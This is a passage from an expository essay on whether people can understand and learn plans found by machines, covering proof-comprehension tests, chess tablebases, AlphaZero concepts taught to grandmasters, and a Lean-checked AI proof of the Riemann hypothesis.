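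The account is harder to apply to a plan that nobody made. Hamami and Morris (2019), in *Plans and Planning in Mathematical Proofs*, looked for plans in the people who produced proofs, not in the proofs themselves. In 2024 they considered proofs by language models, which presumably don't come from a planning process. They answer that a reader can proceed *as if* a rational planner had written the proof. They find this plausible because such proofs look so human, and they give the example of a short proof by induction from a model called NaturalProver. They also point out that mathematicians sometimes find a rational plan for a proof that its author discovered partly by luck.

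For a finished proof, this answer seems right. A plan that makes sense of the proof and helps with the next problem is useful wherever the plan came from. The same answer is riskier for an overseer watching an AI agent at work. She might find a sensible plan that fits the agent's first twenty actions but has nothing to do with how the agent will choose the twenty-first. She can only find out by using that plan to predict the agent's actions and comparing the predictions with what it does.

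### Questions about steps and questions about the whole

The philosopher Jeremy Avigad treats understanding as a set of abilities. These are easier to test than whether someone has reconstructed a plan in her head, which an examiner can't observe. His list, which Hamami and Morris reprint, includes giving an overview of a proof, separating the key steps from the routine ones, and saying where the proof needs each of the theorem's assumptions.

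Mejía-Ramos, Fuller, Weber and colleagues (2012), in *An assessment model for proof comprehension in undergraduate mathematics*, organise such abilities into seven kinds, three local and four holistic. Local comprehension concerns individual statements and the links between them, while holistic comprehension concerns the proof as a whole. Unlike "local" and "global" in explainable AI, these terms do separate the steps from the plan. Applied to the proof about n² + 3n, the model suggests questions like these:

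| Kind of comprehension | Sample question |
|---|---|
| Local: meaning of statements | What does it mean to say that n² + 3n is even? |
| Local: logical status | Does "n = 2k" hold for every n, or only in one case? |
| Local: logical chaining | Why does writing the expression as 2(2k² + 3k) show that it is even? |
| Holistic: high-level ideas | How does the proof work, in one sentence? |
| Holistic: components | If you deleted the lines about odd n, what would the proof still establish? |
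| Holistic: methods | Can you use the same method to show that n² + n + 1 is always odd? |
| Holistic: examples | What is k when n = 7, and what does the proof then give? |

The question about methods comes closest to testing navigation, because the student has to use the plan on a new problem. But students can sometimes answer questions about a proof by matching symbols. To counter this, Mejía-Ramos and colleagues suggest showing students a poor choice of some quantity in the proof and asking why the proof would then fail.

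Mathematicians also mentioned two kinds of comprehension that the researchers hadn't found in the education literature: recognising where a proof stops being routine and recognising why the obvious approach fails. The second matters a great deal for plans. In the proof of Carleman's inequality, for example, the c's make sense only to a reader who knows why the obvious attempt failed.

Tests of this sort seem workable. *Assessing the comprehension of mathematical proofs at the undergraduate level*, a project description published by the American Association for the Advancement of Science, reports that researchers used a theoretical model of proof comprehension to develop valid and reliable tests. Asking for a summary takes less work. Davies (2020), in *Comparative Judgment and Proof*, found that mathematicians judging summaries of proofs most valued references to the method and the key mathematical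 objects. The resulting scores reflected what Davies calls local proof comprehension, but not general mathematical performance. Researchers still don't know how many separate abilities make up proof comprehension, so a good answer to one row of the table may not indicate how well the person would answer the others.

### Testing what a machine has taught

In 1988 the AI researcher Donald Michie proposed three criteria for machine learning. A system meets the weak criterion if its predictions improve as it receives more data. To meet the strong criterion, it must also state what it has learned in symbolic form, such as a set of rules. To meet the ultra-strong criterion, it must also teach people what it has learned well enough that they perform better than they would after studying the data alone.

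Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018) write in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* that nobody had documented an attempt to apply the ultra-strong criterion, mainly because there was no agreed way to measure comprehension. They based their measure on the reading tests schoolchildren take. They define a program's comprehensibility as how accurately, on average, people can use it to classify new cases after studying it briefly and without looking at it again.

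In their first experiment, 78 cognitive science students at the University of Osnabrück read short programs in Prolog, a language for programming with logical rules. All had passed at least one Prolog course. Each program defined a family relationship but called it only "p". For example, p might hold between X and Y if X is the father of Z and Z is the mother of Y. The students answered seven questions about each program, such as whether p held between two particular people. They also had to give p a meaningful name.

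| Relationship | Students who named it correctly | Their mean score out of 7 | Students who named it incorrectly | Their mean score out of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 28 | 6.68 | 46 | 5.15 |
| Grandparent | 50 | 6.56 | 23 | 5.04 |
| Great-grandparent | 54 | 6.76 | 18 | 5.78 |
| Ancestor | 32 | 5.75 | 39 | 3.08 |

Students who could say what a program defined scored higher on all four. This doesn't prove that finding the name helped, since better programmers may have done better at both tasks. But in an earlier pilot with 16 computer science students, some wrote down names for the relationships before answering, without being told to. The researchers assume this made the questions easier.

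The scores of students who chose the wrong name show a weakness in the test. They still averaged more than five out of seven on the first three programs, perhaps because they could trace a few rules through the family tree without knowing what the rules were for. They averaged 3.08 on the ancestor program, where guessing on the five yes-or-no questions alone would earn 2.5 on average. That program is recursive, meaning that its definition of p refers to p itself, so the number of steps to trace varies.

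The researchers also added a subgoal to half the programs that each student saw. It was a helper rule called "p1", which meant "parent" and shortened the definition of great-grandparent from eight rules to three. The helper gave at most a slight benefit. In one version of the experiment, students scored higher on the great-grandparent program with the helper, but the difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.09). Students had to work out what the helper meant before it could help them, because it had no meaningful name.

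The second experiment tested Michie's ultra-strong criterion. The researchers disguised the grandparent relationship as a problem in an invented kind of chemistry. Participants couldn't learn the rule from examples, but they could apply it correctly after reading the version produced by Metagol, a learning system. So people can use a rule that they failed to find, which supports distinguishing generating from the other abilities. But someone can apply a rule to new cases mechanically, so the result doesn't show that participants could have said what each part of the rule was for or changed it to define a different relationship.

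In 2021 Lun Ai, Muggleton and colleagues reported that some machine explanations harmed people's performance. This is a good reason to keep Michie's comparison with people who study without the machine, because a score after the lesson doesn't show whether the lesson helped.

### Predicting what a system will do

The Prolog questions are a forward simulation test, in which a person predicts a system's output for a new input. In a counterfactual simulation test, the person sees the output for one input and predicts how it would differ if the input changed. Both are harder to pass by reciting an explanation, but a person can pass them without grasping a plan.

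*Beyond World Models* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2026) discusses a thought experiment by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter about a computer made of dominoes. Each domino pops back up some time after it falls, so chains of them can carry signals and test whether a number is prime. To test 641, someone places 641 dominoes in the input section. If the machine finds no divisor, a signal runs down the "prime stretch". An observer who tracks every domino could predict this. She could also explain that a certain domino stays standing because none of its neighbours fall, without learning that the real reason is that 641 is prime. The paper uses thought experiments and cases from philosophy to argue about what counts as understanding in AI models, but the point applies equally to a person taking a simulation test.

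A person can also pass without knowing anything about the dominoes. If she knows that the machine detects primes, she can predict its output for 643 or 645. To find out whether she knows how it works, an examiner could say that the section testing for divisibility by 7 has jammed, and ask whether the machine will now classify 77 as prime. She can't answer without knowing the machine's plan. If it tests every smaller number, it will still detect that 11 divides 77. If it saves time by stopping at the square root of 77, about 8.8, it will never test 11 and will wrongly classify 77 as prime.

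Longer plans make simulation scores harder to interpret. Suppose an overseer correctly predicts 95% of an AI agent's next actions, each time after seeing everything it has done so far. If her mistakes are independent, she has only about a 13% chance of predicting 40 actions in a row. Many of her correct predictions may also be easy, such as that the agent will verify a file after copying it, while her mistakes come when the agent moves from one subgoal to the next. But she might also understand the plan perfectly and still be wrong about which of two backups the agent will move first, because the order doesn't matter. A more useful test would be to stop the run partway, change something, and ask her which subgoals are complete and which of the remaining actions still make sense.

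### The feeling of understanding

People can be wrong about whether they understand a plan, so asking them is unreliable, though it would be much simpler. Poincaré noticed in 1908 that some readers say they understand a proof once they are convinced that every step is correct. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil coined the term "illusion of explanatory depth" for this kind of overconfidence.

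Step explanations seem likely to encourage this. Each one answers the question its step raises, so the reader never feels stuck. Nothing prompts her to ask why the author rejected the alternatives, so she may not notice that she doesn't know. In the Osnabrück experiment, students failed to give the correct name 148 times. They gave a wrong name in 126 of these cases, and gave no answer or said they didn't know in only 22. Some were probably guessing, though, and a wrong name doesn't show how confident a student was.

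People may also mistake having access to an answer for knowing it. Weatherall and Wolfson (2026), in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, recount Yehuda Rav's thought experiment about an oracle that can tell whether any mathematical statement is true. Rav thought it would be a disaster for mathematics, because mathematicians develop new methods and concepts while searching for proofs. Someone who could consult the oracle during an exam would get every true-or-false question right without learning any of those methods. To test whether a person has grasped an AI system's plan, one therefore has to take away the system, and preferably its explanations too. Muggleton and colleagues' definition requires this, although their experiment showed the program again beside at least the first question or the naming task.

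### A test on four instructions

The four-instruction sign routine is short enough to test all three abilities. Its first two instructions set d1 to −1 for a negative input and to 0 otherwise, and the last two turn this into the input's sign.

One can check whether a person understands the individual steps by asking for d0, d1 and the carry after each instruction when the input is −7. The first instruction doubles d0 to −14 and sets the carry. The second makes d1 = −1 and sets the carry again. The third makes d0 = 0 + 14 − 1 = 13, with the carry still set, and the fourth makes d1 = −2 + 1 = −1. A correct answer shows that the person can apply the definition of each instruction, but she could do this without knowing that the routine computes the sign of its input.

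**Navigating.** *Change the routine so that it returns 1 for negative numbers and 0 for all others.* The first two instructions separate negative numbers from the rest, so she can keep them, delete the other two and reverse the sign of d1. An input of −7 then gives 1, while 0 and 5 give 0. If she can also explain that the third instruction distinguished zero from positive numbers, which no longer matters, she knows what the parts are for. If she deletes the last two instructions but forgets to reverse the sign, she has recognised the subgoal and made a small mistake in using it.

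A correct program doesn't by itself show that the person understood the original routine. She might have found the program by trying random changes, or ignored the routine and used her own method, such as moving the top bit of d0 to the bottom and clearing the other bits. The examiner should ask her why she kept or removed each instruction.

**Generating.** The examiner has to ask her to write a routine that finds the sign of a number without comparisons or jumps before showing her the four instructions, because afterwards she could answer from memory. If she succeeds, she can produce a plan for this problem without the search program, even if hers is longer. She may fail and still be able to navigate the routine once someone has explained it.

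If she has already seen the routine, the examiner needs a new problem, such as finding the larger of two non-negative numbers, a and b, without comparisons or jumps. One solution is to subtract b from a, which sets the carry if b is larger, and then use the second instruction's trick to turn the carry into −1 or 0. The processor's AND instruction combines this value bit by bit with a − b, which keeps the difference if b is larger and gives zero otherwise. Subtracting the result from a gives the larger number. For a = 3 and b = 8, this is 3 − (−5) = 8. Someone who finds this solution has reused one subgoal from the sign routine and worked out the rest of the plan herself.

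## Can people learn to play strategies that machines have found?

A one-sentence explanation was enough to make the four-instruction sign routine usable. In the 1980s, a chess expert set out to learn a strategy that can take up to 66 moves, but nobody could explain it to him in one sentence.

The strategy is for an endgame in which White has a king and two bishops and Black has a king and a knight. In 1851 Josef Kling and Bernhard Horwitz published a formation in which Black's king and knight shelter near a corner, and for more than a century most experts thought it would hold. Then the American computer scientist Ken Thompson computed a tablebase for the endgame, a complete table of the best moves and the distance to the win for each of some 250 million positions. The table showed that White can usually win, although this sometimes takes 66 moves of perfect play. White can drive Black out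 of the shelter, but then has to stop Black from rebuilding it in another corner.

John Roycroft, a British specialist in chess endings, described his attempt to master this ending in *Expert Against Oracle* (1988). In the spring of 1985, before he had free access to the tablebase, he won eight of ten test positions with a move efficiency of 38%, where perfect play scores 100%. He divided the winning method into five phases and found one of them mysterious. *Deriving Concepts and Strategies from Chess Tablebases* (Guid, Možina and colleagues, 2010) reports that he had only limited success even after he could consult the tablebase freely.

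This is surprising, because in one respect a tablebase is better than any human teacher. Roycroft could set up any position, try any move and see exactly how much worse it was than the best move. He could also check what would happen if Black ran the other way, and the answer would always be right. But a player without the tablebase has to rely on what he can remember, and the tablebase's 250 million correct answers don't include a list of subgoals.

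### Why the middle is hard

Simulations of the same endgame suggest how a phase could come to look mysterious. In *Deeper model endgame analysis*, Andrist and Haworth use an artificial player that chooses its moves using only the tablebase. For each move that keeps the win, it looks up d, the number of moves White would still need, and chooses that move with a probability proportional to 1/(d + 1)<sup>c</sup>, where c is the player's competence. At c = 0 the player picks among these moves at random, and as c grows it comes closer to perfect play.

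Suppose c is 20 and the player has two moves to choose from. If one leaves a win in 3 and the other a win in 4, the player prefers the better move by (5/4)<sup>20</sup> to 1, or about 87 to 1. The preference is much weaker far from the win. If the moves leave wins in 30 and 31, the odds are only (32/31)<sup>20</sup> to 1, or about 1.9 to 1.

The number of nearly good moves matters too. Andrist and Haworth found that this player makes progress more easily when it is close to the win or at the greatest distances from it. In between, near-best moves are plentiful and hard to tell from the best ones, so the player wanders. Starting 31 moves from the win, a player with c = 20 needs 97 moves on average to win with a queen against a rook. With two bishops against a knight, from the same distance, it needs 3,444. (The simulations ignore the rule that lets a player claim a draw after 50 moves without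 a capture or pawn move, and they assume that White never throws the win away.)

By the same measure, the grandmasters David Bronstein and Jan Timman played the two bishops at a competence of about 15. But nobody would expect either of them to take thousands of moves, and Roycroft won eight of his ten positions. People presumably do better than the artificial player because they have subgoals. A subgoal such as getting the king out of a corner gives players something to aim at when they can't perceive the distance to the win. If so, a phase is mysterious when a person has run out of subgoals and has to choose moves much as the artificial player does.

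The American grandmaster Walter Browne had more success with the easier endgame, queen against rook. In an exhibition match, he played the queen against Belle, Thompson's chess computer, from positions in which perfect play wins in 31 moves. He failed to win the first game within the 50 moves the rules allow. He then studied the endgame, tried again, and captured the rook on the 50th move. Andrist and Haworth put his competence at about 19, the highest figure measured in a fallible player up to then.

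### The human window

Donald Michie, who also proposed the ultra-strong criterion for machine learning, used the term "human window" for the range of solutions that people can use. His paper on the idea (Michie, 1982), in *Experiments on the Mechanization of Game-learning*, begins with the usual aims of machine learning, which are to make information more accurate, more plentiful, or cheaper or faster to deliver. Michie then adds that the user should be able to understand the information.

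A solution can fall outside the window by requiring too much memory or too much calculation. A tablebase needs almost no calculation but far too much memory. A person reading one position a second, day and night, would need about eight years to get through the two-bishops table once. The rules of chess fit on a few pages and in principle determine every best move in the endgame, but nobody could do the calculation. A usable method has to store enough to keep the calculation short, but little enough that a person can memorize it.

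The window therefore depends on how someone writes a solution down as well as on the problem. In the early 1980s Alen Shapiro worked on programs that derived rules from examples of chess positions. Earlier programs had tended to produce rules that their users found opaque. In Shapiro's method, "structured induction", an expert broke the problem into smaller ones and supplied examples for each, and the program then derived a short set of rules for each smaller problem. According to his thesis, the resulting rules were understandable and still classified the endgame positions correctly.

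### Ten goals for a bishop and a knight

Guid and colleagues used a similar division of labour for an endgame that many good players have struggled with, the mate with a bishop and a knight against a lone king. White can force mate only in a corner of the colour that the bishop controls. The defender heads for one of the other two corners, and White has to drive the king out and along the edge to a corner of the right colour. With perfect play this takes up to 33 moves, so White can't waste many before reaching the 50-move limit.

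They turned the tablebase for this endgame into ten goals in order of priority. Giving mate, for example, comes before driving the king towards the correct corner. A student looks a few moves ahead for a way to achieve the most important goal that applies, and if she can't find one, she tries the next.

Each rule pairs a goal with the conditions for pursuing it. To build one, the computer uses the tablebase to find a position that its existing rules handle badly. It shows the position to a chess expert, who says which goal White should have and why. If the reason is that Black's king is already at the edge, the computer must use that feature when it works out the rule's conditions from other positions. It then searches for positions in which the new rule leads to poor play and shows them to the expert, who can revise the rule or keep it.

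In one such position, the rule led to a move that gave White a mate in 11, when the best move gave a mate in 6. The expert left the rule unchanged. By the tablebase's standard this is a serious mistake, but a student who makes it is following a method she can remember, and she still wins with plenty of time. An extra condition to find the faster mate would have given her one more thing to remember, perhaps for only a handful of positions.

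The goals also help a student when something unexpected happens. If Black's king runs for a safe corner, for example, she can see which goal she has lost, go back to it and work forward again, without needing a prepared answer to that move. Roycroft seems to have lacked such a goal for at least one of his five phases.

Chess teachers who reviewed Guid and colleagues' instructions for mating with a bishop and a knight considered them suitable for teaching, partly because they make the intermediate subgoals clear. A trial with pupils would be stronger evidence. This case is also limited as evidence about strategies that people could not have found, because chess books explained this mate long before anyone had computed a tablebase. Guid and colleagues showed how to get a teachable method from a machine's perfect play when such a method exists.

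### Concepts from AlphaZero

AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself without seeing any human games, is a better source of strategies that human players might not already have. In the preprint *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) proposed a way to extract new chess ideas from AlphaZero and teach them to grandmasters. The journal version is *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025).

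AlphaZero combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates the chances of winning, with a search that uses the network to explore possible continuations. When the network evaluates a position, each of its layers produces a list of numbers. The researchers searched two of these layers for concepts, and in one of them the list has 16,384 numbers.

They represent a concept as a list of weights of the same length. To find out how strongly a concept is present in a position, one multiplies each of the network's numbers by its weight and adds up the results. To find the weights, the researchers take a line of play that AlphaZero chose and one that its search rejected. They then look for weights w that favour the chosen line at every step t:

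w · z<sub>t</sub>(chosen) ≥ w · z<sub>t</sub>(rejected)

Here z<sub>t</sub> is the network's list of numbers for the position at step t, and the dot stands for the multiplying and adding. Among the weights that satisfy these conditions, the researchers take those with the smallest total size, which makes most of them zero. They also compare the chosen line with alternatives that branch off a move or two later, so the weights don't just reflect a quirk of one comparison. If a plan works by preventing something, they reverse the inequality.

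Suppose, for example, that the lists had only three entries, and the chosen line gave (2, 5, 1) and then (3, 6, 1), while the rejected line gave (2, 3, 1) and then (3, 4, 2). Putting all the weight on the second entry separates the lines at both steps, 5 against 3 and 6 against 4. That entry might be related to how much room White's pieces have, but the method doesn't provide a name for it.

The method therefore draws on the rejected alternatives, which a list of good moves leaves out.

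### Discarding most of the concepts

This procedure yields many concepts, most of them familiar or useful in only one position. Schut and colleagues therefore looked for interesting positions first. They took two versions of AlphaZero that differed by 75 Elo points, the unit of chess ratings, so the stronger would score about 61% against the weaker. They kept positions in which the two disagreed about the best move, because AlphaZero had learned the differences between them late in its training.

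The researchers next filtered the concepts by whether they could be taught. For each concept, they collected positions that exemplify it and found an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move in fewer than 20% of them. They trained this "student" on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. Students trained this way improved considerably more than those trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the concepts.

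The researchers tested each remaining concept for novelty by trying to reconstruct it from the dominant patterns in the network's numbers, first using AlphaZero's games and then using human games. A concept passed if AlphaZero's patterns gave the closer match no matter how many patterns the researchers used. This test eliminated 27.1% of the concepts tested, leaving about 17 of every 1,000 original concepts.

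This measures novelty in games, and a human player could have thought of an idea that doesn't appear in them. The researchers say that parts of the ideas are known from other contexts, and that the surprise is in how AlphaZero combines and applies them.

### Four grandmasters

The students in the final experiment were four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. In the first phase, each grandmaster attempted four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. In the second, they saw the same puzzles with the continuations that AlphaZero had calculated. In the third, they attempted new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

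| Grandmaster | Correct before studying AlphaZero's lines | Correct afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 13 of 52 (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%). They did better on eight of the 13 concepts, the same on three and worse on two. If the lessons had no effect, and each of the ten changes was equally likely to be an improvement or a decline, eight or more would be improvements about 5.5% of the time.

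Schut and colleagues report a stronger statistical result, an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small. The total gain was 11 puzzles over 13 concepts, and two concepts went down by at least one puzzle each, so the eight that went up must have gained at least 13 between them. However those gains are distributed, the standard error across concepts is at least 0.32. The average gain is then at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, instead of the seven implied by the reported error. The result is still encouraging, but much less certain.

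The bigger problem is that the study had no human control group. The researchers compared their AI students with others trained on random positions, but no grandmaster studied random AlphaZero positions before the final test. The second set of puzzles may have been easier, although the researchers divided the puzzles at random. The grandmasters may also have learned only that the answer was likely to be a strange move. The researchers raise this possibility but reply that players at this level look for strange moves anyway. They describe the study as a proof of concept.

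In one of the puzzles, the grandmaster wanted to develop a bishop to e3, a natural move. AlphaZero puts the bishop further along the same diagonal, on g5, and moves it back to e3 if Black attacks it by pushing a pawn to h6. The bishop takes two moves to reach e3 instead of one, but the pawn on h6 weakens the shelter around Black's king. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for less valuable pieces and have the better game. If the pawn were still on h7, White would be losing.

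A spectator could follow all of these moves and still think the bishop's detour was pointless. The detour is aimed at the pawn on h6. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards, even though the researchers warn that their description of the idea may not fully capture it. They also concede that it isn't obvious what its two published examples have in common.

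The scores show that the grandmasters found more of AlphaZero's first moves, but not whether they could have continued if Black had replied differently, for example by not moving the pawn. The grandmasters' comments give a little more evidence of what they understood. In another puzzle, one of them explained the purpose of a quiet queen move, saying that it stopped a knight from reaching a good square, protected a pawn and prepared a pawn push on the other side, which the player called "not natural". The researchers suggest that future studies let players try their own moves against AlphaZero and see its replies, which would come much closer to testing whether they can navigate its plans.

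### Go after AlphaGo

Professional Go players provide a far larger sample, though researchers didn't assign them to any training. In 2016 AlphaGo, another DeepMind program, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, and its 37th move in the second game surprised both him and the commentators. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) covers more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. The researchers used a superhuman program to compare the chance of winning after each player's move with the chance after the program's own choice, generating 58 billion hypothetical game patterns in the process.

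Players made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs appeared. They also played more moves that no human had played before, and these moves became associated with better decisions. But a player may have copied such a move from a program.

*How does artificial intelligence improve human decision-making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) gives some reason to suspect this. It analyzes 749,190 moves by professionals around the public release of a strong Go program. Their play improved most in the early stages of the game, and younger players improved more than older ones. The researchers point out that uncertainty is greatest early in the game, so good advice is most useful then. Opening positions also recur, and players can prepare for them at home. Separating memory from understanding would require looking at how players respond once an opponent has left the prepared line.

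### Teaching people where to look

In *Leveraging artificial intelligence to improve people's planning strategies*, Callaway, Jain and colleagues (2022) taught participants a method of planning instead of particular moves. Participants chose a route through a network of stops, each with a hidden gain or loss. Before setting off, they could pay to reveal what each stop was worth.

In one version, the stops at the end of the route mattered most. Suppose a final stop can be worth anything from −48 to 48 and a first stop only −4 to 4. A good first stop can't make up for a bad final one, so the sensible strategy is to inspect the possible final stops first and end the search after finding an excellent one. The researchers computed the best strategy automatically and built a tutor that gave people immediate feedback on their planning and penalized them with a delay when they looked in the wrong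 place.

People who practised with the tutor improved more than people who had conventional training. The benefit lasted over time and carried over to a harder task, and the approach also worked in an environment with a very different pattern of rewards. The transfer matters because memorised routes would have been no use in the new task. But the strategy is simple enough to state in one sentence, so we can't tell from this experiment how well a tutor could teach a more complex one.

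### Passing a solution on

An organisation that relies on a machine's strategy also needs its members to teach it to one another. Brinkmann, Gezerli and colleagues (2022), in *Hybrid social learning in human–algorithm cultural transmission*, tested this with chains of players in which each player learned a planning task from the one before. Some chains included an algorithm whose biases complemented those of people. Players immediately after the algorithm did better, but the gain soon disappeared down the chain. The researchers suggest that human biases may keep people from preserving an algorithm's solutions. For example, if people dislike routes that begin with a loss, someone will eventually drop the losing first step that makes the rest of the route possible.

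A later experiment had a better outcome. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries in Human Populations* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2025) found that people could understand a machine's strategy, pass it on and preserve it under certain conditions. The strategy has to be one that people would not easily find themselves but can learn, and it has to give them a clear advantage. The last condition may partly explain why people keep some solutions and lose others. A person who can see that an odd-looking step helps has a reason to keep it when she teaches the next person.

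### Where the teaching worked

The clearest successes gave people a description of what to aim for or where to look, which was much shorter than a list of moves. The bishop-and-knight student has her goals, and the route planner knows to start from the destinations. The grandmasters who learned from AlphaZero received only examples, but they could supply some of the missing description themselves because they had spent their lives learning to see patterns in chess positions. Beginners would probably have needed more help.

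Roycroft had the best feedback of anyone, but it wasn't enough, because it didn't give him a subgoal for the phase he found mysterious. People also didn't have to match the machine. The chess expert accepted a mate in 11, and the grandmasters still missed more than half of the final puzzles.

All of this evidence is biased towards teachable strategies. Schut and colleagues discarded more than 98% of their concepts before a grandmaster saw any, and the best-organised chess lesson taught a mate that people already knew. So the studies show that people can learn some strategies from machines, but not how common such strategies are. An overseer usually has to deal with whichever plan the system produces, with no filter to remove unteachable ones first.

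Someone may yet find a good description of the phase that puzzled Roycroft, and the tablebase would make it easy to test. Researchers could teach the description to players who had never studied the endgame, give a second group the same amount of time with only the tablebase, and then count how many positions each group won without the tablebase.

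## What do people understand of AI proofs that a computer has checked?

In 2026, AI systems wrote proofs for some of the most famous problems in mathematics, and other programs confirmed every inference. The experts who would normally explain the arguments had to start working out how they went. They were in a similar position to a chess player with a tablebase, who can look up whether any move is right and still not know how to play the endgame.

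### What the kernel certifies

Most of this checking happens in Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs. Lean turns every proof into one long expression built from axioms, definitions and earlier theorems. A small core program, the kernel, then checks that each part of the expression fits where the proof uses it. For example, if an earlier theorem covers every even number greater than 7, applying it to 10 requires a proof that 10 is even and a proof that 10 is greater than 7. If either is missing, the kernel rejects the whole proof.

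People rarely write these expressions by hand. They type short commands, or let an AI system type them, and Lean builds the expression. The author need not be reliable, because the kernel checks the finished expression. The kernel could contain a mistake, so programmers have written versions of it in several languages. A bug in one version is unlikely to appear in another, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains.

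The kernel doesn't check whether the theorem is the one people care about. In Lean, 3 − 5 equals 0 if 3 and 5 are natural numbers, because natural numbers are never negative. Someone could use natural numbers to state that a company's income minus its spending never falls below zero. The kernel would accept a proof of this, and the theorem would hold however much the company spent.

An author can also slip in an assumption by declaring a new axiom or by writing `sorry`, a placeholder for a missing proof. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* therefore lists what to check besides an error-free build. The build must include the file containing the main theorem, and the proof may use only Lean's three standard axioms. Lean can list the axioms behind any theorem.

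A person can do all of this without knowing why the theorem is true. Some Lean projects, however, record part of a plan. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes the prime number theorem project's "blueprint", which maps every formalised statement and the statements it depends on. Volunteers with a few free hours could pick one goal and work on it. A blueprint gives a reader the subgoals, but not necessarily the reasons for choosing them.

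### Seventeen million lines

There are 78,498 prime numbers below a million. A formula that goes back to Carl Friedrich Gauss predicts about 78,627 (Datta, 2026, *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*), which is 129 too many. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, the error at a million can't exceed about 550, and this limit grows only slightly faster than the square root of the number you count up to. Bernhard Riemann stated the hypothesis in 1859 as a claim about where a function called the zeta function equals zero.

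On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, posted a four-page note saying that he believed he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude. The proof also covered the generalised Riemann hypothesis for a larger family of functions, the Dirichlet L-functions. He published no paper, but he released a Lean library of about 17 million lines in 175,187 files.

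In the note, Alpöge traces the argument to Sergei Stepanov's proof of a similar statement in a setting where polynomials take the place of whole numbers. Stepanov showed that an equation has few solutions by building a polynomial with a zero repeated many times at each solution. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats. If each solution is a zero repeated ten times, the equation has at most 100 solutions.

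Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to vanishing ten times. Alpöge writes that he and Claude had found new ideas in a simpler "toy setting", and that he guided the work to the matching situation in the real problem. There they considered chaining operations called theta lifts, each of which imitates one of Stepanov's repeats. Claude then suggested that, for a weighted count of the primes up to X, the chain should have √X links, or 1,000 when X is a million. Alpöge expects this one line to astonish other mathematicians.

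The mathematician could say where the proof came from and what the chain was for, but he could not vouch for his account of the rest. He writes that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". In a footnote reported in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, he says that he isn't yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out, and that his description of them, taken from a machine-written summary, "might make zero sense".

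Checking the proof took about a day. The first step was to confirm that it proved the right thing, and people had already done most of this. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes a formal statement of the hypothesis that was already in Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean. The statement is that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even number, then the real part of s is ½. Neither Alpöge nor Claude had to write the claim they were proving, which removed one obvious way to end up proving something easier.

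On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities announced that they had full confidence in the proof. IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, reprints their statement. Volunteers put Mathlib's version of the Riemann hypothesis in a separate file, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. Several checkers then accepted the proof. Two of them have been formally proved, relative to set theory, never to accept a false proof. The checkers read an inert export, so malicious code hidden in the library could not have interfered.

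Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, ran a separate check and reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 modules compiled and that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three axioms. A second, independently written kernel checked the 1,484,729 declarations that the theorems rely on and found no errors.

Mathematicians now had a verified proof that nobody understood well enough to explain, and it was for the problem they most wanted to understand. Three months earlier, Tao (2026) had warned in *Mathematics in the Age of AI* that this might soon happen with a major result.

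### From 17 million lines to 76,000

Alpöge's note mentioned a written version of more than 250,000 pages, but a few days later he said the page count was a joke. Business Standard reports that he also conceded that critics of the code were right: "The Lean is full of garbage obviously, but compiles."

According to IT之家's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%*, volunteers tried to delete the garbage with automatic tools that removed everything the final theorems didn't refer to. This cut the code by only about 8%, and they never got the trimmed version to compile. The tools couldn't remove the rest of the waste because the theorems depended on it, although a more direct proof wouldn't have needed it.

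On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published two shorter versions, again written by Claude. The compact one has about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original. Sernau described the method only in outline. The team expanded the definitions to get one long, flat proof, looked for simplifications in it, and packed the result up again. This let them find shortcuts that crossed file boundaries. Some parts needed completely new arguments, including one that removed the material related to Vandiver's conjecture.

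The expanding and repacking mostly changed the presentation, while the new arguments changed the plan, because a group of steps that had served one subgoal was no longer needed. The published descriptions don't specify how much each change shortened the proof, but they show that the length of a first proof is poor evidence about whether people could ever understand a proof of that theorem. At one line a minute and 40 hours a week, someone would need about 136 years to read the original, but only a little over seven months to read the compact version produced five days later.

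A proof that took seven months can still be hard to understand. When someone shortens a Lean proof, the kernel can check that each change leaves the proof valid, but no such test exists for whether a change makes it easier to understand. Sernau's group released a compact version of its proof and a second version meant to be readable, which is about four times as long, at roughly 300,000 lines. No mathematician had read the new proof all the way through when the group released the two versions.

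Mathematicians have learned more from attempts to write the argument out:

| Version | Length | What a reader still lacked |
|---|---|---|
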